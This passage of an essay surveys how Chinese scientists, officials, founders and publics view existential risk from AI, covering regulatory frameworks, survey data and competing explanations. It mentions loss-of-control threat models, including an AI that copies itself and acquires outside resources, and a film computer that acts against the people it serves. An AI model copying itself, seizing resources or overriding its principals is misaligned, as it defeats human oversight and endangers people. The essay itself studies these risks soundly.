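The second version, in September 2025, described a more sudden scenario, in which AI might make an unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it began to acquire resources and copy itself. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and referred to "AI breaking loose". A third version followed in 2026.

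The leap in the Chinese state's published scenario is close to Good's intelligence explosion, and more alarming than the long, gradual change that Liang, the country's most famous AI founder, later described to his investors. But the regulator wrote that a leap was impossible to rule out, and it may not have thought one likely. Its standards for chatbots still put political content first.

In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, more than six years after Gao Wen led the first. According to the official summary, AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and China needed systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. The leadership still wanted to catch up with the United States, and DeepSeek's success that January had made it keener to spread AI through the economy.

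### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree rule

Zhou Bowen had, by his own account, been thinking about AGI since 2016, but he only later began to talk publicly about safety. He spent more than ten years at IBM in the United States and ran AI research at the Chinese retailer JD.com before becoming director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In his first appearance as director, at the 2024 conference where Yao spoke of elimination, he called for research to shift towards safety.

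Zhou's best-known proposal, the "AI-45° Law", is that AI systems should become safer as fast as they become more capable. On a graph with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, this would produce a line rising at 45 degrees. Zhou thinks the real line is much too flat because safety is lagging behind capability.

The picture makes the imbalance easy to grasp, but nobody has a common unit for measuring safety and capability. A laboratory could turn an 11-degree line into a 45-degree line without changing its models, by counting each safety improvement as five points instead of one. The rule also concerns only the speed of improvement, so if safety starts 30 points behind capability, progress at 45 degrees will keep it 30 points behind.

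*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that METR, an American group that tests AI systems, had published a similar graph shortly before Zhou introduced his. Zhou may have borrowed the idea. METR's graph had dangerous capabilities on one axis and protective measures on the other, which makes it easier to apply than Zhou's, because a developer can check whether it has the protection that a particular capability requires.

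Zhou's technical programme sorts safety methods into three layers. Methods in the lowest layer train a model to behave roughly as its makers want, those in the middle let people examine and correct it, and those in the top have it reflect on its own actions and values. The essay describes this as a list of promising areas, not a plan, and notes that nobody has reached some of the goals on it, such as a full understanding of what happens inside a large model. It also finds no obvious difference between how Zhou's laboratory trained SafeWork-R1, which the laboratory presented as safe by design, and how other models are trained.

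Even so, Zhou has spent money on the problem. His laboratory is one of the most active in China on AI safety, where it has done much more than Huang's BAAI, and it has produced much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

### Concordia AI

Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI in Beijing, is the most direct link between the Chinese and Western safety communities. He said on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Chinese AI* that he became interested in AI at Tsinghua about ten years earlier, when AlphaGo made him think about how people should govern such systems. He then worked with a research centre that began at Oxford, where Bostrom had his institute, and around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release GPT-2. After returning to Beijing, he worked with BAAI on an early set of AI principles. He later signed the extinction statement.

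Concordia helps write national standards, advises companies on safety, and organises meetings between Chinese and foreign experts. Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory have written a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI and tested more than 20 models. In a survey of the field, Concordia counted about 31 groups in China that had published at least a few papers on AI safety.

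Altman founded an AI company after similar conversations, but Tse founded an organisation that advises AI developers and the officials who regulate them. Tse says the technology and policy worlds are much more closely connected in Chinese cities than Silicon Valley is with Washington. That makes advising a more promising way to influence AI in China, though it also means advisers depend on staying welcome in both worlds.

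### China's counterpart to a safety institute

Several Chinese groups wanted to become the national AI safety institute after the Bletchley summit. New bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng announced a Chinese AI safety network in June 2024 and later led a separate institute for Beijing. The role went to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Fu Ying and her colleagues presented in Paris in February 2025.

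The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the government did not have to choose among them. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and when Singer and colleagues examined it, they found that it had no staff, budget or research teams of its own. The British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. Some of the association's members test models, but the association itself mainly represents China abroad.

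Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. Both the English and Chinese texts of its launch document propose early warnings about AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

In the same month, the American government was moving away from this language. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the Paris summit that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". President Trump had already cancelled his predecessor's order on AI, and in June his administration removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name. Many Americans were still worried. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe has gathered 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter. But worried scientists in China had gained an official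 platform just as those in America were losing influence in Washington.

### Is it meant for foreigners?

Some Western observers think Chinese talk of AI risk is a performance for Western audiences. Thomas Mahnken, of an American defence think tank, told Congress in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC about all the risks". If he is right, American caution gives China an advantage, and Chinese signatures on international statements encourage that caution while China gives up nothing.

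The association is the best evidence for a version of this view. Its website exists only in English, and Singer and colleagues think the government supported it mainly to take part in international discussions. American officials were interested in such discussions. *AI Safety in China #17* reports that the national security adviser Jake Sullivan raised AI safety and risk with Xi on a visit to Beijing in August 2024.

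The view that the warnings were meant to mislead Americans fits the scientists much less well, since Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo have mostly spoken about the danger in Chinese to Chinese audiences. That would have been a poor way to mislead Americans, and its main effect would have been to make Chinese readers more worried. The governance framework and the industry commitments also address Chinese developers. Officials may support the scientists for diplomatic reasons while the scientists mean what they say. Mahnken's suspicion that the conversation did not exist in China at all was already wrong when he voiced it.

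## What surveys show about researchers and the public

Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi are no more typical of Chinese AI researchers than Sam Altman and Elon Musk are of American ones. A few professors can be alarmed while thousands of their colleagues rarely think about extinction. Very few surveys have asked people in China about it, and those few used different questions from the Western ones, so they don't settle how common the worry is.

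### Four surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents to each survey. In one question, respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a stricter test than this report's definition of AGI.

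| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of such machines | Median chance of an outcome as bad as extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The percentages for 2016 and 2022 come from a question about whether the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", as AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports. Those for 2023 and 2024 come from a more specific question about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). A respondent who expected machines to rule over living humans forever could therefore also give a high number.

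AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers, and about a tenth replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median answer to the extinction question was 10%, and a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 25% or more. The mean was 18.3% because a minority gave very high numbers.

Even the 5% figure from 2016 is hard to reconcile with Andrew Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars. But respondents worried more about other things. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Asked about the next five years, 34% wanted faster progress and 34% wanted slower.

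In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that set up the sceptical panel of 2009, objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that each respondent answered two of four versions of the question, and that all four gave similar results. The result therefore doesn't depend on one phrasing, but this doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because all four versions mention extinction. Portfolio reports that when another survey let more than 4,000 researchers name their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance when asked and still be more concerned about deepfakes.

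It is also unclear how much thought respondents gave their estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a smaller study of what drives such estimates, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. AI Impacts also probably reaches too few people at the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

In a newer survey, the news site Cybernews questioned only 103 researchers in early October 2026. Of these, 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

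### Researchers in Asia expected human-level AI sooner

Only the first of the four AI Impacts surveys has a regional comparison among its main findings. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that respondents from Asia expected machines to outperform people at all tasks "much sooner" than North Americans did. This counts against Chan's explanation, at least for researchers. If Chinese researchers were calm because they thought powerful AI was far off, one would expect them to give later dates than Americans.

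The survey's "Asia" includes Japan, South Korea and India as well as China, and with only 352 respondents worldwide, the regional groups are small. The respondents were also researchers, and the founders of Chinese companies may have thought differently. Predicting an early date doesn't imply fear either, since the Asian respondents of 2016 may have been as cheerful about the prospect as Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky once were.

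The dates researchers predict also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, they gave 2042 for machines that could do every task but 2098 for the automation of every occupation, a gap of 56 years between nearly identical questions. But Grace and colleagues asked Asians and North Americans the same questions, so their regional comparison is more trustworthy than one between separate surveys.

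### Zeng Yi's survey of strong AI

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey that asked Chinese respondents directly about existential risk in the early summer of 2021, before ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 could have influenced the answers. The survey defined "strong AI" as AI that matches or surpasses humans in every aspect of intelligence. It received 1,032 valid responses, about 29% of them from people who studied or developed AI.

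About 76% thought strong AI was possible and 77% thought people should develop it, yet 68% said it would pose an existential risk to humans. If the same people answered the questions about development and risk, at most 23% did not favour development, so at least 45% of the sample thought people should develop strong AI even though it would pose an existential risk.

Of the 63 Chinese respondents who held honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies, 72% saw an existential risk and 79% favoured development. The founders of OpenAI also wanted to build something they thought might end humanity, but the Chinese respondents seem to have had different reasons. Zeng and Sun list the reasons these respondents gave, such as higher productivity, protection from natural disasters and exploration of the universe. The list does not include the American founders' argument that somebody worse would otherwise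 build the technology first.

The 68% figure probably overstates how worried Chinese researchers were. Zeng's team posted an open link and sent it to their own contacts on WeChat, so people who shared Zeng's interests were more likely to see it and answer. Respondents from outside AI were also more convinced of the danger than those who worked in it. The team asked only whether strong AI posed an existential risk, not how large the risk was. Someone who put the chance at 1% could truthfully say yes, so comparing 68% with AI Impacts' 5% doesn't show that the Chinese respondents were more worried.

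Zeng and Sun's figures don't justify their view that their respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than researchers abroad did. Such a difference would support Chan. They compare a foreign estimate of about 2109, for 90% confidence, with the 89% of their own respondents who chose any date, including "after 2120". That 89% would include someone who expected strong AI in the year 3000. Their respondents' answers varied widely, with 2050 the most popular and "after 2120" second.

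### Students at two universities

Three years later, a survey of students found far less concern. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024. 17% agreed that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race", while 64% disagreed and the rest were neutral or uncertain.

Wording may explain part of the gap between 17% and 68%. Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, so their respondents had to imagine that it existed. Corvino and Li asked about "machines with AI", and only half of their students believed that AI would one day be smarter than humans. A student who doubted this could dismiss the threat in the 2024 survey but might have called strong AI dangerous in the 2021 survey. Corvino and Li's students could also choose a neutral answer, and some may have thought a threat was possible without worrying about it.

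Corvino and Li compare their result with a 2023 YouGov poll in which 44% of American adults thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. But the poll covered American adults in general, whereas the Chinese respondents were students at the country's two most selective universities. Students at MIT and Stanford would be a fairer comparison, because people close to a technology are often more hopeful about it than the public. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Portfolio cites, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to be good for the country over the next twenty years, but only 17% of American adults did.

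The students also ranked misaligned AI as the least likely cause of human extinction on a list that included nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. American adults put AI last in a nearly identical question, so the ranking doesn't show that the Chinese students were less worried than Americans. When the students ranked the dangers of AI alone, existential risk received the second-most first choices, behind surveillance and loss of privacy.

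People who live under an authoritarian government may give pollsters safe answers, and these students had to supply a WeChat ID to be paid. But more than a quarter of them chose surveillance as their greatest concern, though other answers would have been safer in Beijing. At least on that question, they do not seem to have been just repeating what officials would like to hear.

The students were less enthusiastic than Americans about a pause in AI development. About 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months and 43% opposed one. Support was similar in the 2023 survey by Zeng's centre. In American polls from that year, between 51% and 61% were in favour, depending on the wording.

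### Optimism and fear of extinction

Most international polls that include China ask about AI in general. In a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which Corvino and Li cite, 78% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, the highest share in any country polled. The American figure was 35%. By 2025, optimism had risen by another 9 percentage points in China, but by 12 in Germany and 10 in France, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In the latest survey, from Ipsos (2026), 83% of Chinese respondents were excited about AI.

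People can be excited about AI and still distrust it or feel nervous about it. In the same survey, 79% of Chinese respondents said they did not always trust AI tools but used them anyway, the highest share among the Asian and Pacific countries that Ipsos compared. In India, 79% were excited and 63% were nervous, so at least 42% were both.

Americans can also like AI and fear that it will destroy them. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said very or somewhat likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) notes that 85% of chatbot users in the same survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. A poll about helpfulness alone would have missed the fear, and polls of Chinese people that cover only benefits and excitement could miss it too.

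The newest large poll on extinction did not include China. In September 2026 the research company Public First questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. More than half in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "destroy humanity", including close to two-thirds in the United States, Britain, France and Canada, according to Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru AI începe să sperie. Se cere o pauză*. Much of the Western public therefore now shares the founders' old worry. It is unknown whether ordinary people in China do, because the Chinese evidence comes from one group of elite students and one informal sample taken before ChatGPT.

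### How a sample can create a gap

Survey results can depend more on the choice of respondents than on anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of the audience at a public debate on AI risk at Harvard. Before the debate, the organisers asked a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' extinction question. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend a debate on AI risk are evidently not a typical group.

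Online polls in China reach city dwellers more easily than villagers, which creates a less obvious bias. Suppose that in both China and America, 80% of people in cities and 50% of people in the countryside are excited about AI, and that half of each population lives in cities. The true figure is then 65% in both countries. If the American sample has the right mix but the Chinese one is 90% urban, the poll will show 77% in China and 65% in America, a 12-point gap that comes entirely from the sample.

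But this kind of bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap that Ipsos found. Suppose its Chinese sample represented only half of the country's adults, and 78% of that half saw more benefits than drawbacks. Even if every other Chinese adult disagreed, 39% of all Chinese adults would still see more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. The gap in general optimism is therefore probably real, though smaller than it looks.

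Willingness to admit ignorance also differs between countries. ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence [人工智障]* points out that very many Chinese respondents answered "don't know" in the World Risk Poll, another international survey, and surprisingly few Americans did. If Americans guess on questions that Chinese people decline to answer, the Chinese will appear less afraid even when both groups know and feel the same things.

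Surveys of researchers have a different problem, because it is unclear how to classify the many people who studied in China and now work in California or London. Sorting by place of study counts them as Chinese, although their colleagues and their reading may be largely American. Sorting by workplace counts them as Western and leaves only those who stayed in China or returned in the Chinese group. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, reports that most groups of researchers replied to AI Impacts at similar rates in 2023. That makes it less likely that one group dominated the results by replying more often, but it does not settle how to classify an engineer from Tsinghua who has spent ten years at Google.

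## Explanations of the difference

The Tsinghua engineer at Google also makes it harder to explain attitudes to AI by nationality. Writers have offered at least six explanations of why founders in the two countries talk so differently about extinction. A good way to test them is to compare people within one country. For example, Sam Altman was frightened and Mark Zuckerberg was not, and something that all Americans share cannot explain that difference.

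### Religion, philosophy and science fiction

*The AI Apocalypse*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council in the US, finds the same structure in stories about AI as in Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world, where chaos comes before a new Eden. People who grew up with such stories might find an AI apocalypse easier to imagine than people who grew up in China would. Liang Fang, who heads safety and governance work at Concordia AI in Beijing, similarly told The New York Times that Chinese culture treats people as an integral part of nature, and that since AI comes from nature too, it seems more like a companion than a threat. Hürriyet's *Yapay zeka kıyameti ne kadar olası?*, a Turkish account of the Times report, adds that a Chinese blogger compared Western fears to *Frankenstein* and said that China has no such tradition of storytelling.

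A prediction can resemble a myth and still be right. Nuclear war would look much like the biblical end of the world, but people fear it because of what the bombs do. Norbert Wiener's example of a bottle factory that ruins its owner involves no Eden or apocalypse. The resemblance therefore doesn't support the SSRC essay's conclusion that warnings about AI are less important for policy.

Chinese tradition also contains several attitudes to machines. Big Think describes the Mohists, an ancient school that defended invention against the Confucian ideal of passing on what already exists, and Shen Kuo, an eleventh-century Neo-Confucian who saw no conflict between Confucius and technology. Some Daoist texts seem to reject machines altogether. Chinese Buddhism has its own prophecies of a final age of decline, which inspired several rebellions. If Chinese founders had been very afraid of AI, Chinese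 tradition could have been used to explain that too, for example by citing Daoist suspicion of machines.

Science fiction is a more recent influence. Jordan Schneider, who edits a newsletter on Chinese technology, told Thompson that the people building AI in the West were shaped by the stories they read when young, such as Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games*. In the novels, machines far more intelligent than people look after a rich and free society. Schneider calls this "sort of a hot take", but Elon Musk named SpaceX's landing platforms after spaceships in the books. Banks's novels explain the founders' hope better than their fear, and may help to explain why people who feared the machines wanted to build them instead of campaigning to ban them.

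Chinese readers have plenty of stories about extinction too. In Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, aliens set out to take the Earth, and in *The Wandering Earth* people move the whole planet to escape a dying sun. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* argues that the popular films based on his work celebrate science and organised human effort, whereas American culture is full of stories of doom. But tens of millions of Chinese cinema-goers have seen the first *Wandering Earth* film, in which a space-station computer calculates that the Earth is lost and prepares to abandon it against the wishes of the people the computer serves. An astronaut stops the computer by setting it on fire.

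Old traditions such as Confucianism and Christianity are also a poor explanation for a recent change in attitudes. Semafor traces Chinese faith in technology back to the early twentieth century, when students and intellectuals looked to "Mr. Science" to cure the country's weakness. It reports that AI is the first new technology in living memory to inspire apprehension in China instead of unrestrained enthusiasm. That apprehension is not necessarily about extinction, but it developed within a few years, while the traditions stayed the same.

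Differences within the West are stronger evidence against the cultural explanation. The founders of Google Brain and Facebook's laboratory did not build AI out of fear, though both laboratories were as Western as DeepMind. In China, Andrew Yao and Zhou Zhihua warned that machines might eliminate people or threaten their survival. Culture cannot account for who gives such warnings, though it may affect how readily an audience accepts them.

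A narrower cultural explanation works better. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that AGI has always been the "anchor" for how people in the United States see AI, so they ask whether AGI is close after every safety incident or mathematical breakthrough. China's leaders look at the same events without AGI in mind. Interpreting events in terms of AGI is a habit that people learn from others in particular communities.

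### Money and careers

Nick Corvino, who surveyed the students at Tsinghua and Peking University, met plenty of talented people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time. In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, he argues that the main obstacle is a lack of money. Worrying about AI can be a well-paid career in San Francisco or London, but in China it is "more of a hobby", because there are few jobs beyond underfunded doctorates and a handful of posts.

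Two laws make it hard for donors to change this. The Charity Law requires Chinese charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign non-profits to open a registered office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee the system. Money for a temporary project has to go through the partner's bank account, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Corvino cites Shawn Shieh's finding that many Chinese non-profits got 80–90% of their funding from abroad before the Overseas NGO Law and 80–90% from within China in the years after it.

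EconoTimes reports that a 2023 amendment added the wording that puts charity work under the Party's leadership. Corvino also quotes this wording as evidence of what the government wanted in 2016, but it is better evidence of how the government sees charity now.

Corvino gives these figures for the two countries:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Billionaires | 539, worth $2.2 trillion | 989, worth $8.4 trillion |
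| Charitable donations in 2023 | About $21 billion | $557 billion |
| Share given by companies | 77% | 7% |
| Share given by individuals | 22% | 67% |

He estimates that Western donors spend $250–600 million a year on AI safety. If that sum is taken as a share of all American giving, the same share of Chinese giving would be about $9–23 million. The smaller scale of Chinese philanthropy could therefore explain why the field is small there, but not why it has "basically no money", as Corvino puts it. China also has many rich people. One ten-thousandth of its billionaires' wealth would be $220 million, nearly the low end of his estimate for the West. He thinks Chinese donors keep to causes the government already approves of, especially health and education, and that scandals have made many people distrust charities.

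None of these figures measures what independent safety researchers in China receive. The estimate for the West is Corvino's own, and EconoTimes points out that the Chinese statistics group AI safety with all other scientific research, which received 14.6 billion yuan in 2023. AI safety research in China is also growing without much help from donors. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and 20 of the 28 main research groups were at universities.

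The lack of independent money in China may affect the kind of work people do more than the amount. When Corvino became interested in AI safety in 2019, its ideas sounded like science fiction, and researchers could pursue them without first winning over officials or political allies. Someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not been to high school, would have little chance in a system based on degrees and rank. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds a related weakness in the views of Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, who recognise the dangers but seem vague on some of the details, as though nobody had argued with them the way people do on LessWrong.

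Some Chinese participants in online discussions of AI safety go further and claim that effective altruism is poorly received in China. They say that engineers there listen to the case for AI risk with interest and would work on it for a good salary, but consider it naive to work unpaid for the benefit of strangers. In their view, the altruism puts engineers off more than the strange technology does. Others think that a plain appeal to keep the human species alive would be well received. These are the impressions of a few people, but they are compatible with Corvino's view, since engineers who want a salary will not work on AI risk until somebody offers to pay them.

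A lack of donors explains much less about founders. The Charity Law came into force in September 2016 and the Overseas NGO Law in January 2017, according to ChinaFile's *How are NGOs in China Faring under the New Law?* (2017). DeepMind and OpenAI already existed by then, and China had no counterpart to either. Sending money to China was easier before these laws, but donors worried about extinction had little to send. Shane Legg formed his fears before effective altruism had a name. Liang Wenfeng didn't need donations because he paid for DeepSeek out of his trading fund.

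Philanthropy may still have affected whom a founder met. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board through a grant from Open Philanthropy, but nobody with money and similar views was in a position to ask Liang for a board seat.

### Behind in the race

Kyle Chan attributes the difference to Chinese companies' limited access to computing power and slower progress, which make the point at which AI might start improving itself out of control seem a long way off. Engineers at some of China's top laboratories regard the apocalypse as a "first-world problem", according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint (2026). Researchers there say they still trail the Americans by months or more.

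80,000 Hours, an organisation close to effective altruism that favours slowing AI down, reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. Researchers estimate that this difference alone should put Chinese models about 13 months behind American ones. It says the actual gap is about six and a half months, largely because of *distillation*, in which a company asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers.

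Neither gap is long enough to make the danger distant. If, in January 2028, American companies build an AI that can improve itself dangerously, a company 13 months behind them will build one in February 2029. A Chinese founder who expects decades of safety must therefore disagree with the Americans about when American companies will build such an AI, and being behind them is not a reason for that disagreement.

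A better version of the explanation depends on what people see at work. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Journal that staff at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress is faster there. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers and expect to benefit from what the Americans learn about alignment. Followers can let others encounter the dangers first, but this is risky because the American work may not transfer to a different model, and a system that escaped from an American laboratory would spread beyond America.

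Being behind can also increase fear, as it did for OpenAI's founders, who were behind DeepMind and Google in 2015. Musk thought the winner might rule the world, so every month behind made things worse. Liang expected cheaper rivals to undercut any leader, so he had less reason to panic about being behind. The two companies were in a similar position, but their founders reacted differently because they expected different things to happen after somebody won. In a 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers in Asia also expected human-level machines sooner than those in North America did.

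A country's position in the AI race better explains its government's attitude. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese policy has moved in cycles since 2017, following the country's view of its own technological and economic strength. A major state-affiliated think tank reasons almost exactly as Chan does. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, it accepts that AGI might escape human control but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely to happen soon.

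If Chan is right, Chinese founders should begin to worry as they catch up, and one may already have begun. In July 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised what he called "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars to understand how AI makes decisions. The following month Zhipu said it had matched Mythos, the Anthropic model that finds security flaws automatically. Tang has only made a promise, but no Chinese founder is known to have made one on this scale when the American lead was larger.

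### Intelligence with a body

Perhaps Chinese scientists are calm because they have a different machine in mind. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that Americans imagine software writing better software, whereas Chinese thinking tends towards *embodied AI*, which learns by acting in the physical world. She takes the clearest description from Zhang Peng of Zhipu. It works roughly like this:

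1. A model learns to handle images and the physical world as well as language.
2. It uses a "world model" to predict what will happen if it acts.
3. It acts through a robot's hands and feet.
4. The results go back into its training, and it starts again with a better model.

Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, says he wants the robot because text and pictures contain only what people have already expressed, so a machine that learns only from them will eventually run out of new things to learn.

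This too is recursive self-improvement, but each round has to wait for events in the physical world. If a round takes a month with software and a year with robots, three years is enough for 36 rounds of software improvement but only three with robots. People would have much more time to notice a mistake. Someone who expects AGI to arrive this way has less reason to fear an intelligence explosion.

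Other researchers confirm that the idea is common in China. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, describes a nationwide move towards embodied AI as a path to AGI. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* quotes Chinese scientists who call it a paradigm for achieving AGI. But CSET notes that Chinese authors use "embodiment" for virtual bodies as well as physical ones. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, an interview with a leading Chinese AI scientist, gives the example of Tongtong, a virtual child who began in a little room with a few toys. A simulated child can practise far faster than a real robot, so embodied AI will not necessarily develop slowly.

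The people whose opinions are best documented do not fit the theory either. Zhang Bo pioneered embodied AI in China in the 1980s, and Andrew Yao considers it crucial for AI's understanding of the physical world, yet both are among the scientists who have warned most seriously about losing control of AI. Liang Wenfeng shares the American view that software will build its own successor and robots will come last, yet he sounds calm. Three people are a very small sample, but if embodiment were the source of the calm, one would expect the opposite pattern.

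Chinese companies lack chips but have an enormous manufacturing industry, so they have good reason to favour a theory in which robots matter more than computing power. American companies have the chips and favour a theory in which chips are decisive. Qian does not claim that the belief in robots came first. If the shortage of chips led to that belief, her explanation is partly Chan's in another form.

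Qian also shows that Chinese laboratories are building self-improving software whatever they think about AGI. In February 2026 MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-supported Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, but Qian doubts that they were hiding anything, because automating the work is useful even to people with no theory about where it leads. Chinese laboratories could reach the danger that Americans fear without having discussed it.

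Officials may like robots for reasons that have little to do with AGI. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China's government named embodied AI among the fields to encourage and told researchers to "explore pathways" towards AGI. Qian thinks the government mainly wants machines to make up for a low birth rate and a shrinking workforce.

### The government's job

Afra Wang, who writes about AI in Silicon Valley and China, points out that Chinese officials can cut off an entire city's electricity. She told The New York Times that it would be hard to convince people with so much power over the physical world to fear something inside a computer. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), The Straits Times' reprint of the New York Times report, says Beijing would probably respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible.

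The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* connects China's approach to AI with the Party's notion of *shehui guanli* (社会管理), or "managing society", which holds that society is naturally unstable and that the state has to watch, regulate and sometimes suppress it to prevent chaos. An official who thinks this way will worry first about what people might do with AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that, according to Mint, described AI as a threat to Party rule, critical infrastructure, data security and the military. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) says Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use the technology to tear society apart.

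A founder under such a government may think that preventing catastrophe is the government's job and that his own is to comply. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around China's main AI conference, finds that the country's leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. Companies have to get on a government list before they launch an AI product to the public. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* counts more than 6,000 on the list and describes a small industry of vendors who offer to handle the paperwork.

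Companies that think of safety as compliance tend to neglect whatever the rules leave out. Chinese law does not require developers to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. Only five of the ten leading Chinese companies reported the results of any safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026.

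The belief that people could stop a dangerous AI by unplugging it is probably mistaken. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies let anyone download their models, so a power cut in Hangzhou would not stop a copy running in Texas. Some Chinese officials evidently realise this, because the internet regulator's safety framework describes an AI that copies itself and acquires outside resources.

Limits on speech are the other part of the explanation. Lawfare finds that Chinese people can complain in public about scams and lost jobs, especially if they present their complaints as a contribution to responsible government, but that openly opposing AI as a tool of surveillance is much more dangerous. The authorities do not block the subject of extinction, however. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examines more than 60 pieces in the mainland Chinese media about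 four Western essays on the safety of advanced AI. Most summarized the essays credibly and conveyed their urgency, though they often avoided discussing the rivalry with America and the Party's control.

Those omissions matter because OpenAI's founders feared a dictator at least as much as they feared extinction. A Chinese founder could hardly announce that he was building AGI to prevent a dictatorship. Censorship is therefore a good explanation for why Chinese founders did not repeat the American argument about dictatorship. It is a weaker explanation for their silence about extinction, because Yao discussed extinction openly at a conference in Shanghai and Liang did not mention it even to his own investors.

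The state may have had a deeper effect on what founders thought they could achieve. Altman and Musk believed a private group could get to AGI first and then decide what became of it, a plan that assumed the government would not take it over. DeepMind's founders thought they could hold Google to conditions. In China the government could take over any technology it considered important enough, so founding a company to keep AGI in safe hands would make sense only if the founders trusted the government with it. No Chinese founder is known to have given this as a reason for not trying, but it would be an obvious one.

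### A small circle of people

Chance played a large part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. For example, Shane Legg began thinking about AGI because of a book, and he and Demis Hassabis met their first large investor at a party. If a few of the founders had never met, perhaps nobody in the West or China would have founded an AI company out of fear of human extinction.

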